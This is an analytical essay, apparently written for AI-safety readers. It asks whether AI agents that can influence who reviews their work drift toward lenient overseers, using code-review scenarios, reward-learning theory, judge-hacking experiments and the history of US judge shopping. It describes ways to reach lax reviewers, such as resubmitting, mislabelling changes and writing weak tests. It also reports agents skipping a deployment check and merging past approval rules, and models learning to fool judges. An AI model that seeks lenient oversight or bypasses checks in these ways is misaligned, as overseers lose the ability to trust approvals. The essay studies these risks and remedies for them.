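# Would an AI Allowed to Pick Its Overseers Drift Toward the Most Lenient Ones?

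## What does it mean for an AI to choose its overseer?

An AI system chooses its overseer when its own behaviour affects who grades, reviews or approves its work. An overseer is any person or system whose verdict rewards, corrects, approves or blocks what an AI does, such as a human rater during training or a second AI model that reads the first one's code. Some overseers let through more bad work than others. The worry is that an AI that can influence who oversees it will gradually shift toward the ones that let through the most. Courts have long faced a similar problem, called forum shopping, in which litigants file in the court where they expect the best result. Many courts respond by assigning judges at random.

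Suppose a company uses a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software on a user's behalf. The company requires one approval for every change, and the agent may send each change to any of three AI reviewers. The security reviewer takes an hour and passes 5% of seriously faulty changes, the general reviewer takes ten minutes and passes 10%, and the quick reviewer takes one minute and passes 40%. The agent sees only the reviewers' decisions, not these rates, but after a few hundred changes the decisions show which reviewer tends to approve.

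If the agent always picks the quick reviewer, 40% of its faulty changes get through. If the company picks the reviewer at random, about 18% do. If the agent can take a rejected change to the next reviewer until someone approves it, about 49% get through, more than with the quick reviewer alone. This is because a faulty change is then blocked only if all three reviewers reject it, which happens 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 51%, of the time, assuming they err independently.

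The numbers are invented, but AI review of AI code is common. On GitHub, the main site for sharing software, contributors propose changes as "pull requests", which others review before anyone merges them into the product. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) counted 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review, 8.8% of the agent-written ones it identified. In 208,145 of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. People may also have reviewed many of these. But since September 2026, GitHub has let an AI reviewer's approval count toward the number a project requires if an administrator turns the option on (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

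### How a model learns from verdicts

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it on feedback, using ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from reward. The model under training is called the policy. Given a request x, it produces a response y with some probability. The reward is a number s(x, y) that scores the response. Training adjusts the policy to raise its average reward. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on grading criteria written by AI, expresses this as maximising the expected value of s(x, y) over the training requests and the policy's responses to them. The formula has no separate term for whether a score was deserved, so an overseer's mistaken scores count as much as its correct ones.

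Having people supply every score is slow and expensive. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two responses, y and y′, to the same request x and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. If people preferred y, training pushes the reward model's score r(x, y) above r(x, y′), commonly by minimising −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward model can then score new responses without a person reading them.

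An AI judge is a model that scores or approves another model's output. It can be a reward model or an ordinary language model with written instructions. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes pairwise preferences and rubrics, which are lists of criteria, as the two dominant forms of feedback for tasks where no automatic check can settle the answer. In *RubricArmor*'s version of rubric feedback, an AI judge marks each criterion 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and the reward is the fraction passed.

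*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a judge's verdicts are used as rewards, training may reinforce the judge's systematic errors. If an AI judge regularly overlooks missing error handling, a policy can leave error handling out and get the same reward for less work. This can happen with a single fixed judge, but a policy that chooses its judge could also learn which judges overlook which errors.

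### How a deployed agent asks for approval

After training, an agent still needs an overseer's approval for its more consequential actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such arrangement. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file. In auto mode, it can read files and edit inside the project without approval, while an AI judge reviews actions with more potential for damage. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When the judge refuses an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and a person takes over. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a comparable arrangement for its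 coding agent, with a separate agent as reviewer.

In both products the settings determine the overseer, and the agent has no say. Users do, and they often choose less oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. An AI can also get to choose its own overseer, in several less visible ways.

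### Where the choice comes in

The simplest way for an AI to choose its overseer is to name the reviewer. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a workflow in which software ranks possible reviewers by expertise, workload and familiarity with the code, and whoever wrote the change picks from the list. If an AI agent wrote the change, the agent could pick. Choosing how thorough the review will be is similar. GitHub (2026) lets whoever requests an AI review select a "Lite" or a "Balanced" one each time.

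An agent may also decide whom to ask, or whether to ask at all. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines this at Bashi AI, a London startup where coding agents worked through the accounts of human staff. Over two weeks, 71 of 263 merged changes rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. Manji, who was the technical lead, had set up this arrangement. Some of the approvals relayed his own decisions, but no record showed which. On another occasion, an agent merged a chain of changes through branches that the approval rule did not cover.

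An AI that decides when to ask for approval is also, in effect, choosing its overseer, because the same person can be stricter at one time than at another. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session and swapped one routine permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

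Resubmission means submitting the same or nearly the same work again after a reviewer rejects it. This is often harmless, since the author may have fixed the fault, and GitHub lets authors request a new AI review after making changes. But an AI reviewer may give a different verdict on the same work. If it passes a faulty change 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, the change has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

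Coding agents also routinely write the tests that their own code has to pass, and a weak test is a lenient overseer that the agent made rather than found. The software around the tests can also be at fault. At Bashi AI, a merge script that agents ran recorded failed checks as passing.

Finally, an agent can influence a router, the program that decides which overseer receives which work. You et al. describe a system whose router analyses a piece of text and selects the most relevant AI judges from a pool. The text's author has no access to the router but can influence its selection through what it writes. Similarly, if a company sends documentation changes to a light reviewer and everything else to a strict one, an agent that labels its change "documentation" affects which reviewer it gets.

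### Leniency is not the same as approval

Leniency is the probability that an overseer approves work that should fail. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this doesn't establish that they are lenient, because most of those prompts are probably for safe commands. The testers' results are better evidence because every tester faced a command that should have been refused. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's AI judge blocked 89% of the same ones. Leniency was therefore about 86% for the testers and 11% for the judge.

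Overall accuracy can also hide leniency. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on office work, human reviewers graded items without seeing the AI judge's decisions and agreed with 92.9% of its rulings. Most of that agreement came from easy passes, because most of the work was good. The judge passed 29.5% of the items that reviewers failed but failed only 3.3% of the items they passed. An agent that learned to rely on this judge would benefit from its bias toward passing work.

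Such figures depend on someone knowing which work should fail. When *Beyond fabrication* (2026) had a second AI judge regrade 30 research papers written by AI agents, the second judge failed 5.4 percentage points fewer of the checked items. That comparison alone doesn't show whether the second judge was too generous or the first too harsh. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had twelve AI agents grade one another and found that the higher-ranked agents tended to give lower marks. The paper cautions that this does not make the stricter judges more accurate.

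There are also good reasons to prefer one overseer to another, such as speed and expertise. The wrong reviewer can do harm. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, reported an experiment in which Claude solved 91.4% of 116 coding problems alone, but only 82.8% when a second agent could rewrite its answers. The second agent fixed three failures and broke thirteen correct solutions. An agent would be right to learn to avoid that reviewer.

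These good reasons can also pull toward leniency. Anthropic's judge works in two stages, a fast filter that leans toward blocking and a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The slower check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions let through from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real cases. OpenAI similarly accepted that its code reviewer would catch somewhat fewer faults, reasoning that people bypass a slow or noisy check. The agent in the example may therefore choose the quick reviewer for its speed, its few false alarms or its tendency to miss faults, and we can't tell which from a log of where the work went.

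### Drift and strategy

Drift is a gradual shift of choices toward lenient overseers, whether intended or not. Training can produce it without intention, because each training step makes whatever the policy did before a high reward more likely. If the policy wrote some code, sent it to the quick reviewer and received a high reward, both the writing and the sending become more likely, even if the policy has no concept of leniency. A deployed agent might drift without further training, for instance by keeping notes on which reviewer approved what.

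A strategic agent recognises that a reviewer is lax and sends work there because the work would fail elsewhere. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) separate this kind of danger from one that needs no strategy. They write that training an agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Separately, they note that their reviewing agent offers no protection against a model that strategically hides its intent. Plenty of behaviour falls between the two. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent whose deployment command failed a preliminary check and which ran the command again with a flag that skipped the check. The agent seems to have been overeager to solve the problem, without any long-range plan, but it still bypassed the check.

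Drift and strategy should produce different patterns of choices. A drifting agent would send both sound and faulty work to the quick reviewer. A strategic agent would have reason to send only its faulty changes there, and to build a good record by sending its sound work to the security reviewer. The strategic agent could therefore be more dangerous even though its choices look better overall.

In most software, a lax reviewer lets through bugs that someone finds later. The stakes are higher when the reviewer decides whether an AI system is safe to release or to run with less supervision. Suppose one in ten systems up for approval is dangerous, and safe systems always pass. An approved system then has about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous if its overseer passes 5% of dangerous systems, and about a 4% chance if its overseer passes 40% of them. If the system helped choose its overseer, anyone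 relying on the approval should assume a risk closer to 4%, but they may have no way of knowing this because both overseers issue the same approval.

### The comparison with courts

There is still little direct evidence on AI systems that choose among overseers, but litigants have long chosen among courts. They have strong reasons to want a favourable judge, their filings are public, and courts have changed their rules in ways that allow before-and-after comparisons. The parallel is limited because a lawsuit has an opposing side that can object, and because a judge who favours plaintiffs may be right on the law, and so not lenient in the sense used here. Lawyers also choose on purpose, which makes them a closer model for an AI that seeks lenient overseers strategically than for one that drifts toward them without intending to.

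Much of the evidence comes from the United States federal courts, whose trial courts are divided into 94 districts with more than 600 active judges. A lawsuit may often proceed in any of several courts, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes, which makes forum shopping possible. Within a district, the judges decide how to divide the cases. Shanor (2023), in *Submission of a Proposal to Adopt a Rule to Increase the Randomness*, a request for a national rule, traces that freedom to a federal statute and shows how widely local practice varies.

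Courts usually pick a case's judge at random from a pool, and the parties have no control over the draw, according to U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024). *Random Assignment of Federal Judges Is Important to Retain Public Confidence* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, describes how clerks once shuffled index cards with judges' names on them and assigned each new case to the judge on the top card. Software now makes the draw. Random assignment also stops judges from picking their cases.

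Random assignment, however, requires more than one judge to draw from. Many districts are split into geographical divisions so that people don't have to travel far to court, and some draw only from the judges of the division where the plaintiff files. The Northern District of Texas has seven divisions. In Fort Worth, a new case is randomly assigned to one of three judges, but in a single-judge division, where one judge receives all or nearly all new cases, a plaintiff picks the judge by filing there. Brookings, a Washington research institute, calls random assignment in such a division "a principle without an object". Forum shopping aimed at one judge is called judge shopping, and patent owners made heavy use of it in Waco, Texas. *Judge Shopping, Explained* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns against the practice, compares ordinary forum shopping to a prosecutor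 striking some jurors from a randomly selected pool, and judge shopping to a prosecutor placing jurors on the panel.

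## Why would free choice lead to lenient judges?

An AI that is rewarded when its work is approved gets more reward from an overseer who approves more, so if it plans ahead, it has a reason to seek out a lenient one. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise theory of such planning. It studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it, and so can steer people's feedback as well as learn from it.

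### A child asks for career advice

The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent which career to aim for. The parent answers "banker" or "doctor", and the child adopts the answer as its goal. It is easier to succeed as a banker, so the child gets a reward of 10 with that goal and 1 with the goal of becoming a doctor.

Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". Asking then teaches it nothing, and it chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask. It asks its mother because her answer leads to more reward. A coding agent that knows how its reviewers judge is in a similar position. A reviewer who passes 40% of faulty changes is easier to satisfy than one who passes 5%, and the agent sets its own goal when it chooses which of them reviews the change.

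Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking its mother, whatever the career. It still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get through its father. But it would have scored 1 point higher by both a banker's standard and a doctor's if it had asked its father. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. Similarly, an AI might split a change into awkward pieces so that it goes to a lenient reviewer, even if every reviewer would prefer the change whole.

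### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

In the paper's sense, a learning process is any rule that turns the record of what an agent did and saw into probabilities for what its goal should be. Write h for the complete record and R for a possible reward function, meaning a goal expressed as a score for each record. P(R | h, ρ) is then the probability that the learning process ρ gives to R after h. The expected reward function after h is the average

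e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R.

Before it acts, the agent also has a prior ξ, its beliefs about which environment it is in. In the example, these are its beliefs about what each parent would answer. The process is unriggable if the sum

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point in the record. If the agent can change the sum by choosing another policy, the process is riggable.

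*Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's plain-language account of the work, compares this to conservation of expected evidence, the principle that nobody can expect new evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction. If a coin toss decides the goal, an agent learns the goal by looking at the coin, but the chance of heads before it looks is still one half. If the agent can place the coin heads up instead, it makes heads certain. It has then chosen its own goal, although the process still formally looks like learning.

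Uninfluenceable is a stricter condition. It requires a rule η that fixes the probability of each reward function in each possible environment μ, so that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).

The right goal is then a fact about the world, and the agent's actions affect only how much it learns about that fact. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced, as the child's three possible priors show. The child follows the same rule in each case and adopts whatever answer it gets.

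| What the child believes | Expected goal after asking the mother | Expected goal after asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
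| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

The middle row is the subtle one. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, and a child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. η would have to make each career the right goal in the same environment, which no rule can do. The child still determines its career by choosing a parent, but it doesn't know in advance which parent to choose.

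A coding agent that doesn't know which reviewer is lenient starts out in roughly this position. As it sees more decisions, it learns which reviewer tends to approve, and its situation becomes more like the bottom row.

### Why unriggable is not enough

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an agent can abuse even an unriggable process. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and normally the agent earns a reward if it wins. Before the toss, however, it can choose to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Either way, there is a one-half chance that the agent's goal will be a win for white, so the expected goal stays the same and the process is unriggable. But the agent does better by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

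Averages can hide the same thing in code review. If a company checked only whether each reviewer received an equal share of an agent's changes, it would miss a strategic agent that sent the lenient reviewer only faulty work.

### The counterfactual remedy

The paper's remedy is to tie the agent's goal to what would have happened if the agent had behaved in some fixed, harmless way. Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope as an example. If the agent's goal is whatever someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't affect it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own goal. But if the goal is what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing in it is pointless, because the agent's message carries no information about what would have been there without it.

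Formally, the designer picks a default policy π and defines

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ).

For each environment, this method defines the right goal as the conclusion the original learning process would have reached under the default policy. It can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For code review, the equivalent would be to judge a change by the verdict of the reviewer the company would have assigned if the agent had expressed no preference.

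Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy on a small grid. The father stands one step from the agent's starting point, and the mother two steps away in the other direction. Money lies one step up and a stethoscope one step down. Reaching the money earns 10 if the goal is banking, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 if the goal is medicine, and each move subtracts 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent gives the two goals equal weight. Under the default policy, the agent walks to the mother, so her answer defines the correct goal. The researchers trained two agents by trial and error, one with the original process and one with the counterfactual version.

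| Beliefs about the parents | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either career equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother was certain to say "banker", the standard agent still walked over to ask her, because banking would become its goal only once it heard the answer. The counterfactual agent went straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent asked neither, because staying uncertain let it count half of the banker's reward, while an answer would have left it with the harder goal. When all combinations of answers were possible, the standard agent asked the father because he was closer, and it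 pursued the wrong goal whenever the parents disagreed.

The comparison was bound to favour the counterfactual agent, since the mother's answer was both that agent's target and the measure of success. The experiment is more useful for the kinds of failure it revealed. In one, an agent avoids asking because it expects an unwelcome answer. This is a concern for oversight, where an agent may be able to decide whether its work needs approval.

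The remedy also has a practical drawback. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance. A commenter on *learning and manipulating learning* raises a different problem. Suppose the goal is to make the teacher smile, and nothing the agent does can change that goal. The process is unriggable, but the agent still has a reason to drug the teacher. Similarly, fixing which reviewer counts would stop an agent from seeking out a lenient one, but not from trying to fool the reviewer it has.

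### Drift without a plan

Armstrong and colleagues' theory describes an agent that knows the relevant probabilities and chooses its policy accordingly, but drift toward lenient judges requires much less than that. The following derivation, which doesn't come from their paper, illustrates this with invented pass rates.

Suppose three AI judges pass flawed work 5%, 20% and 50% of the time. A learner sends a share p_i of its flawed work to AI judge i, whose pass rate is f_i, and gets a reward of 1 for each pass. Its average pass rate is m = Σ p_i f_i. The learner gradually shifts its work toward AI judges that pass more than the average and away from those that pass less:

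dp_i/dt = p_i (f_i − m).

Biologists use the same formula, the replicator equation, to describe how organisms that reproduce faster than average become more common. To find how fast the average pass rate changes, multiply each change in share by that AI judge's pass rate and add up the results:

dm/dt = Σ f_i p_i (f_i − m) = Σ p_i (f_i − m)².

The last step works because the terms p_i (f_i − m) add up to zero, so replacing the f_i that multiplies each term with f_i − m doesn't change the sum. The result is the variance of the pass rates, weighted by how much the learner uses each AI judge. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) gives a short proof of the general result, which takes this form when each type's own rate stays constant. Because a variance is never negative, the average pass rate can't fall, and it keeps rising as long as the AI judges in use have different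 pass rates.

If the pass rates are constant, each judge's share at time t is proportional to its starting share times exp(t × f_i). *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) describes the same dynamics as a learner that adds up each option's past payoffs and weights the options by the exponential of their totals. If all judges are used equally at the start, the shares change as follows.

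| Time t | Share to the 5% judge | Share to the 20% judge | Share to the 50% judge | Average pass rate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 25% | 0.035 |
| 1 | 27% | 31% | 42% | 29% | 0.036 |
| 5 | 8% | 17% | 75% | 41% | 0.024 |
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 94% | 48% | 0.006 |

How long this takes depends on the learning rate. If each round multiplies an AI judge's weight by exp(0.01 × f_i), then t = 10 is 1,000 rounds. By then nearly half of the flawed work passes, up from a quarter at the start, although no AI judge has changed its standards. The equations contain only shares and pass rates, so this can happen without the learner intending it.

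GRPO, a common method for training language models, works in a broadly similar way. The model writes several responses to the same request, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a replicator-style equation for this method and compares it to natural selection. Responses sent to a lenient AI judge would score above their group's average more often, so training would also favour sending work to that judge.

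The variance formula only approximates real training. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes and Morrill, 2019) explains that standard policy-gradient methods include an extra step that the replicator equation leaves out. With that step, the average for the three AI judges would rise at a speed of Σ p_i² (f_i − m)², which at the start is a third of the speed the variance formula gives. The average still couldn't fall, but the learner would drift very slowly toward an AI judge it rarely tried, and not at all toward one it never tried.

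### What slows or stops the drift

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model moves away from its starting policy, which limits the drift but doesn't remove its cause. According to *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), the best policy under such a penalty gives each option its starting weight times exp(η × reward), where a larger η means a weaker penalty. With η = 10, the three-judge example would stop at the bottom row of the table. With η = 2, it would stop with 51% of the flawed work going to the most lenient AI judge and an average pass rate of 32%.

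Drift stops if the AI judges all have the same pass rate, because the variance is then zero. The oversight can still be poor, since three AI judges that each pass half of all flawed work cause no drift. In practice, overseers differ a lot. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one in which a language model passed 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of maths problems and a rule-based checker passed none. In another study, single symbols and stock opening phrases fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, but GPT-o1 only 6.0%.

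Drift also stops if all the work is sound and every overseer passes sound work. If only a tenth of the work is flawed, the differences between overall pass rates shrink to a tenth and their variance to a hundredth. Drift then takes ten times as long to produce the shares in the table. But if strict overseers also reject some sound work, even an agent that makes no errors will drift away from them. Assigning overseers at random would take the choice away from the agent.

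### Feedback as evidence

In all of these examples, approval is the reward. An agent could instead treat approval as evidence about a fixed goal, such as whether its code works. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares the two approaches on a grid where an agent should collect diamonds but has a faulty reward function that rewards rocks. A user will correct the function if the agent walks over to them. An agent that maximises its reward does best by altering the function so that it rewards both rocks and diamonds. An agent that wants what the user wants treats the correction as evidence of what that is, so it goes to the user as soon as it can. It would also disregard corrections from a source it knew to be untrustworthy.

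The three AI judges show why this removes the pull toward leniency. Suppose half of an agent's work is flawed and all sound work passes. A pass from the strictest judge raises the probability that a piece of work is sound from 50% to 95%, while a pass from the most lenient judge raises it only to 67%. The lenient judge passes more work, 75% compared with 52.5%, but each pass is weaker evidence, so the agent's confidence averaged over passes and rejections stays at 50% with either judge. The agent can't expect to become more confident by choosing the lenient judge, and it learns more from the strict one. Active Teacher Selection, a method in which a learner chooses which teacher to consult, uses such differences in what teachers' answers reveal.

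The agent does have to know how lenient each overseer is. If it wrongly believes that all three are as strict as the strictest, it will take every pass to mean that the work is 95% likely to be sound. It can then expect an average confidence of 71% from using the lenient AI judge, which again looks like the better choice. *Reward Tampering Problems* identifies this as a central difficulty. The agent never observes the true goal, so it can't learn from data how feedback relates to that goal, and the designers have to specify the relation. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative or press people too hard for information.

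There may not be a fixed goal to learn about, either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that an AI can change the preferences of the person who evaluates it. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. Bob hates this the first time, and the AI loses 100 points, but he then becomes a believer and gives it 100 points each time after that. An AI that maximises its total reward will convert him. It makes its overseer more lenient instead of looking for a lenient one. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and finds that each either allows unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful.

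### How the work itself can get worse

So far the drift has changed only which judge sees the flawed work, but it can also make the agent less careful, because verdicts affect how much care it learns to take. Suppose sound work always passes, and careful work incurs time and computing penalties equal to 0.6 of the reward for passing. When the agent uses the three AI judges equally, careful work raises its chance of passing from 25% to 100%. That adds 0.75 to its expected reward, which is more than the penalty. After the drift, flawed work passes 48% of the time, so care adds only 0.52. This is less than the penalty, so further training would favour careless work.

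*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows how far quality can fall under a single lenient AI judge. Wang trained a small language model on school maths problems, using the approval of different AI judges as the reward. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer. At the start, each judge's threshold was set so that it passed 80% of correct solutions. At those thresholds, two small judges passed 45% and 43% of wrong solutions, and a larger one passed 16%. By the end of training, the small judges accepted essentially all of the model's answers to new problems, but the share that were correct had fallen from 33% to 9% under one and 2% under the other. Under the larger judge, it stayed at 33%. A control run that rewarded correct answers ended at 32%, so the lenient judges probably caused the decline.

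The judges also passed more wrong solutions as training went on, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that looked right. In the later stages, the two small AI judges passed 99% of wrong solutions and the larger one passed 47%. The three-judge example holds pass rates constant, so it understates the danger in this respect.

The kind of error matters too. Rad and colleagues find that if an overseer's mistakes are random, learning continues, though more slowly, as long as the overseer passes a larger share of good work than of bad work. In the three-judge example, the difference between these shares falls from 0.75 to 0.52 as the drift proceeds, which would slow learning without reversing it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found worse outcomes when a model could learn to trigger the mistakes. They trained models on arithmetic with a checker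 that also accepted any wrong answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly and their progress levelled off. When it was "python", they learned to write pretend code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero.

An AI can also trigger mistaken approvals by sending its work to a lenient overseer. This doesn't change the work itself, so it seems closer to the "Certainly" case, where improvement stalls. Egashira and colleagues attribute part of the stall to the fact that once nearly every response passes, hardly any scores above the average, so training has little to reinforce. Using a perfectly accurate checker at every tenth step prevented most of the stalling, but the "python" case needed one at every second step.

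Mistaken approvals don't always do measurable harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on either a weak set of about three tests per task or a stronger set of about a hundred. In the main experiment, the weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, and about half of the wrongly rewarded solutions had real bugs. But after 400 training steps, the model trained on the stronger tests was only 0.2 points better on new tasks. The share of wrongly rewarded solutions hardly changed during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the model to exploit the tests. Harm may still appear with longer training or larger models.

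If quality does fall, the drift speeds up, because an agent with more flawed work gains more from leniency. Pass rates may not reveal the drop in quality. Suppose 10% of an agent's work is flawed and it uses the three AI judges equally. They pass 92.5% of its submissions, including flawed work that makes up 2.5% of the total. After the drift, the pass rate would still be 92.5% if the flawed share had risen to about 14.5%, but flawed work that passes would make up about 7% of submissions, nearly three times as much as before.

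## How do litigants reach the judges they prefer?

In 2021, about a quarter of all US patent suits were filed in Waco, Texas, a city with little technology industry. Its only district judge heard every civil case filed there. Plaintiffs who challenge federal policies and large companies that file for bankruptcy have also concentrated their cases before a few judges. The three groups relied on different rules, but all could predict their judge, or narrow the possibilities to one or two, before they filed.

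### Patent suits in Waco

Alan Albright had been an intellectual property lawyer for almost two decades when he joined the federal court for the Western District of Texas in September 2018. He was the only district judge in its Waco Division, which had received about 3 patent cases a quarter in the year before he arrived. IPWatchdog's *Newest Patent Rocket Docket Waco Texas* (2019) counted 24 in his first five months, and by 2020 the average was over 200 a quarter. *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024) puts Waco's share of all US patent suits at more than 20% in 2020 and 25% in 2021. *As Albright's Patent Reign Ends, Where Will Cases End Up?* (Davis, 2022) gives 23% for 2021.

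Two rules together made this possible. Since a 2017 Supreme Court decision, *TC Heartland*, a patent owner can sue a US company only in the state where the company is incorporated or in a district where it has a regular place of business. Many companies could therefore avoid being sued in the Eastern District of Texas, a long-standing favourite of patent owners. But as the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth (2020) pointed out, many of them could still be sued in the Western District, which includes Austin and San Antonio. The venue test applies to the whole district, but the court assigned judges by division. A patent owner could therefore sue a technology firm because it had an office in Austin, file the case in Waco and be certain of getting Albright.

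In the Eastern District, a plaintiff can in effect choose its judge by selecting a division from a drop-down box when filing, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2023). Keeping the case before that judge can be harder, because the defendant may ask to move it to a more convenient court. Albright denied most of these requests, even after an appeals court repeatedly reversed him. Today's General Counsel's *One Judge Rocket Docket Fights To Retain Cases* (2021) describes a precaution against transfer, in which the patent owner creates a shell company with an exclusive licence that covers only the Western District.

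Litigants seem to have been drawn to the judge rather than the district. *Welcome to Waco! The impact of judge shopping on litigation* (Helmers and Love, 2025) found that Austin averaged 16 patent cases a quarter before Albright joined the court and 11 afterwards, although the same venue law applied in Austin and Waco.

Much of Albright's attraction for patent owners was procedural. A company accused of infringement can ask a board at the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel the patent, and the board does this more often than courts do. But its reviews take about 18 months, and it often declines to review a patent if a trial is due before the review would end. Albright's standard schedule set trial for about 18 months after an initial conference, so patents asserted in Waco were much more likely to avoid review. In his first three years, he also denied every motion to reject a patent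 for covering something unpatentable, such as an abstract idea.

Ganglmair and colleagues model the patent owner's decision. Let ω be its chance of winning at trial and N the future income it loses if its patent is invalidated. If it loses at trial, it also loses the patent with probability μ_L in Waco and a higher probability μ_H elsewhere. W_L is the award it could win in the Western District, and W_H is the best award available in any other district. Leaving aside the cost of switching courts, it files in Waco if

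(1 − ω)(μ_H − μ_L) · N/2 ≥ ω(W_H − W_L).

The left side is the value of the lower risk to the patent, and the right side is what the owner gives up by suing in Waco. N is halved because, in the model, the parties settle, each side is equally likely to make the final offer, and only the defendant's offer reflects the risk to the patent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the patent is worth $10 million in future income, and the risk of losing it is 80% elsewhere and 40% in Waco. The left side is $400,000 for an owner with an 80% chance of winning and $1.4 million for one with a 30% chance. A favourable court is worth more to plaintiffs with weaker cases, just as a lenient overseer is worth more to an AI whose work is faulty.

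The opportunity also led to new lawsuits. Helmers and Love estimate that Albright's arrival brought 1,341 additional patent cases to the district by mid-2021. To find out how many had moved from other courts, they compared suits filed elsewhere that plaintiffs could have filed in the Western District with suits that they couldn't have. The first group shrank by about 881 cases relative to the second, and those cases presumably went to Waco. Plaintiffs would probably not have filed the other 460 at all without Albright's arrival. A few of these may have replaced suits against companies that plaintiffs couldn't sue in the district, though Helmers and Love think this was rare.

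About 85% of the increase came from firms that enforce patents without making products. Their cases were often cheap to bring but expensive to fight. Helmers and Love estimate that the extra suits from these firms cost defendants at least $200 million. Similarly, an agent with a lenient reviewer might submit changes it would otherwise have dropped or fixed. Plaintiffs could choose Albright until July 2022, when the district began assigning Waco's new patent cases at random.

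### Suits against federal policies

A federal policy affects people across the country, so its opponents can often choose among many courts. They once needed a connection to the division where they filed, but Congress removed that requirement in 1988, according to the Brennan Center. Some districts still impose it themselves.

In *The Growing Abuse of Single-Judge Divisions*, law professor Vladeck counted at least 29 suits that Texas had filed against Biden administration policies in federal courts in the state by early 2023. Vladeck had filed a brief supporting the federal government in one of them.

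| Where Texas filed | Suits |
|---|---|
| Victoria | 8 |
| Amarillo | 7 |
| Fort Worth | 4 |
| Galveston | 4 |
| Lubbock | 3 |
| Tyler | 2 |
| Midland | 1 |
| Austin, Dallas, El Paso, Houston and San Antonio | 0 |

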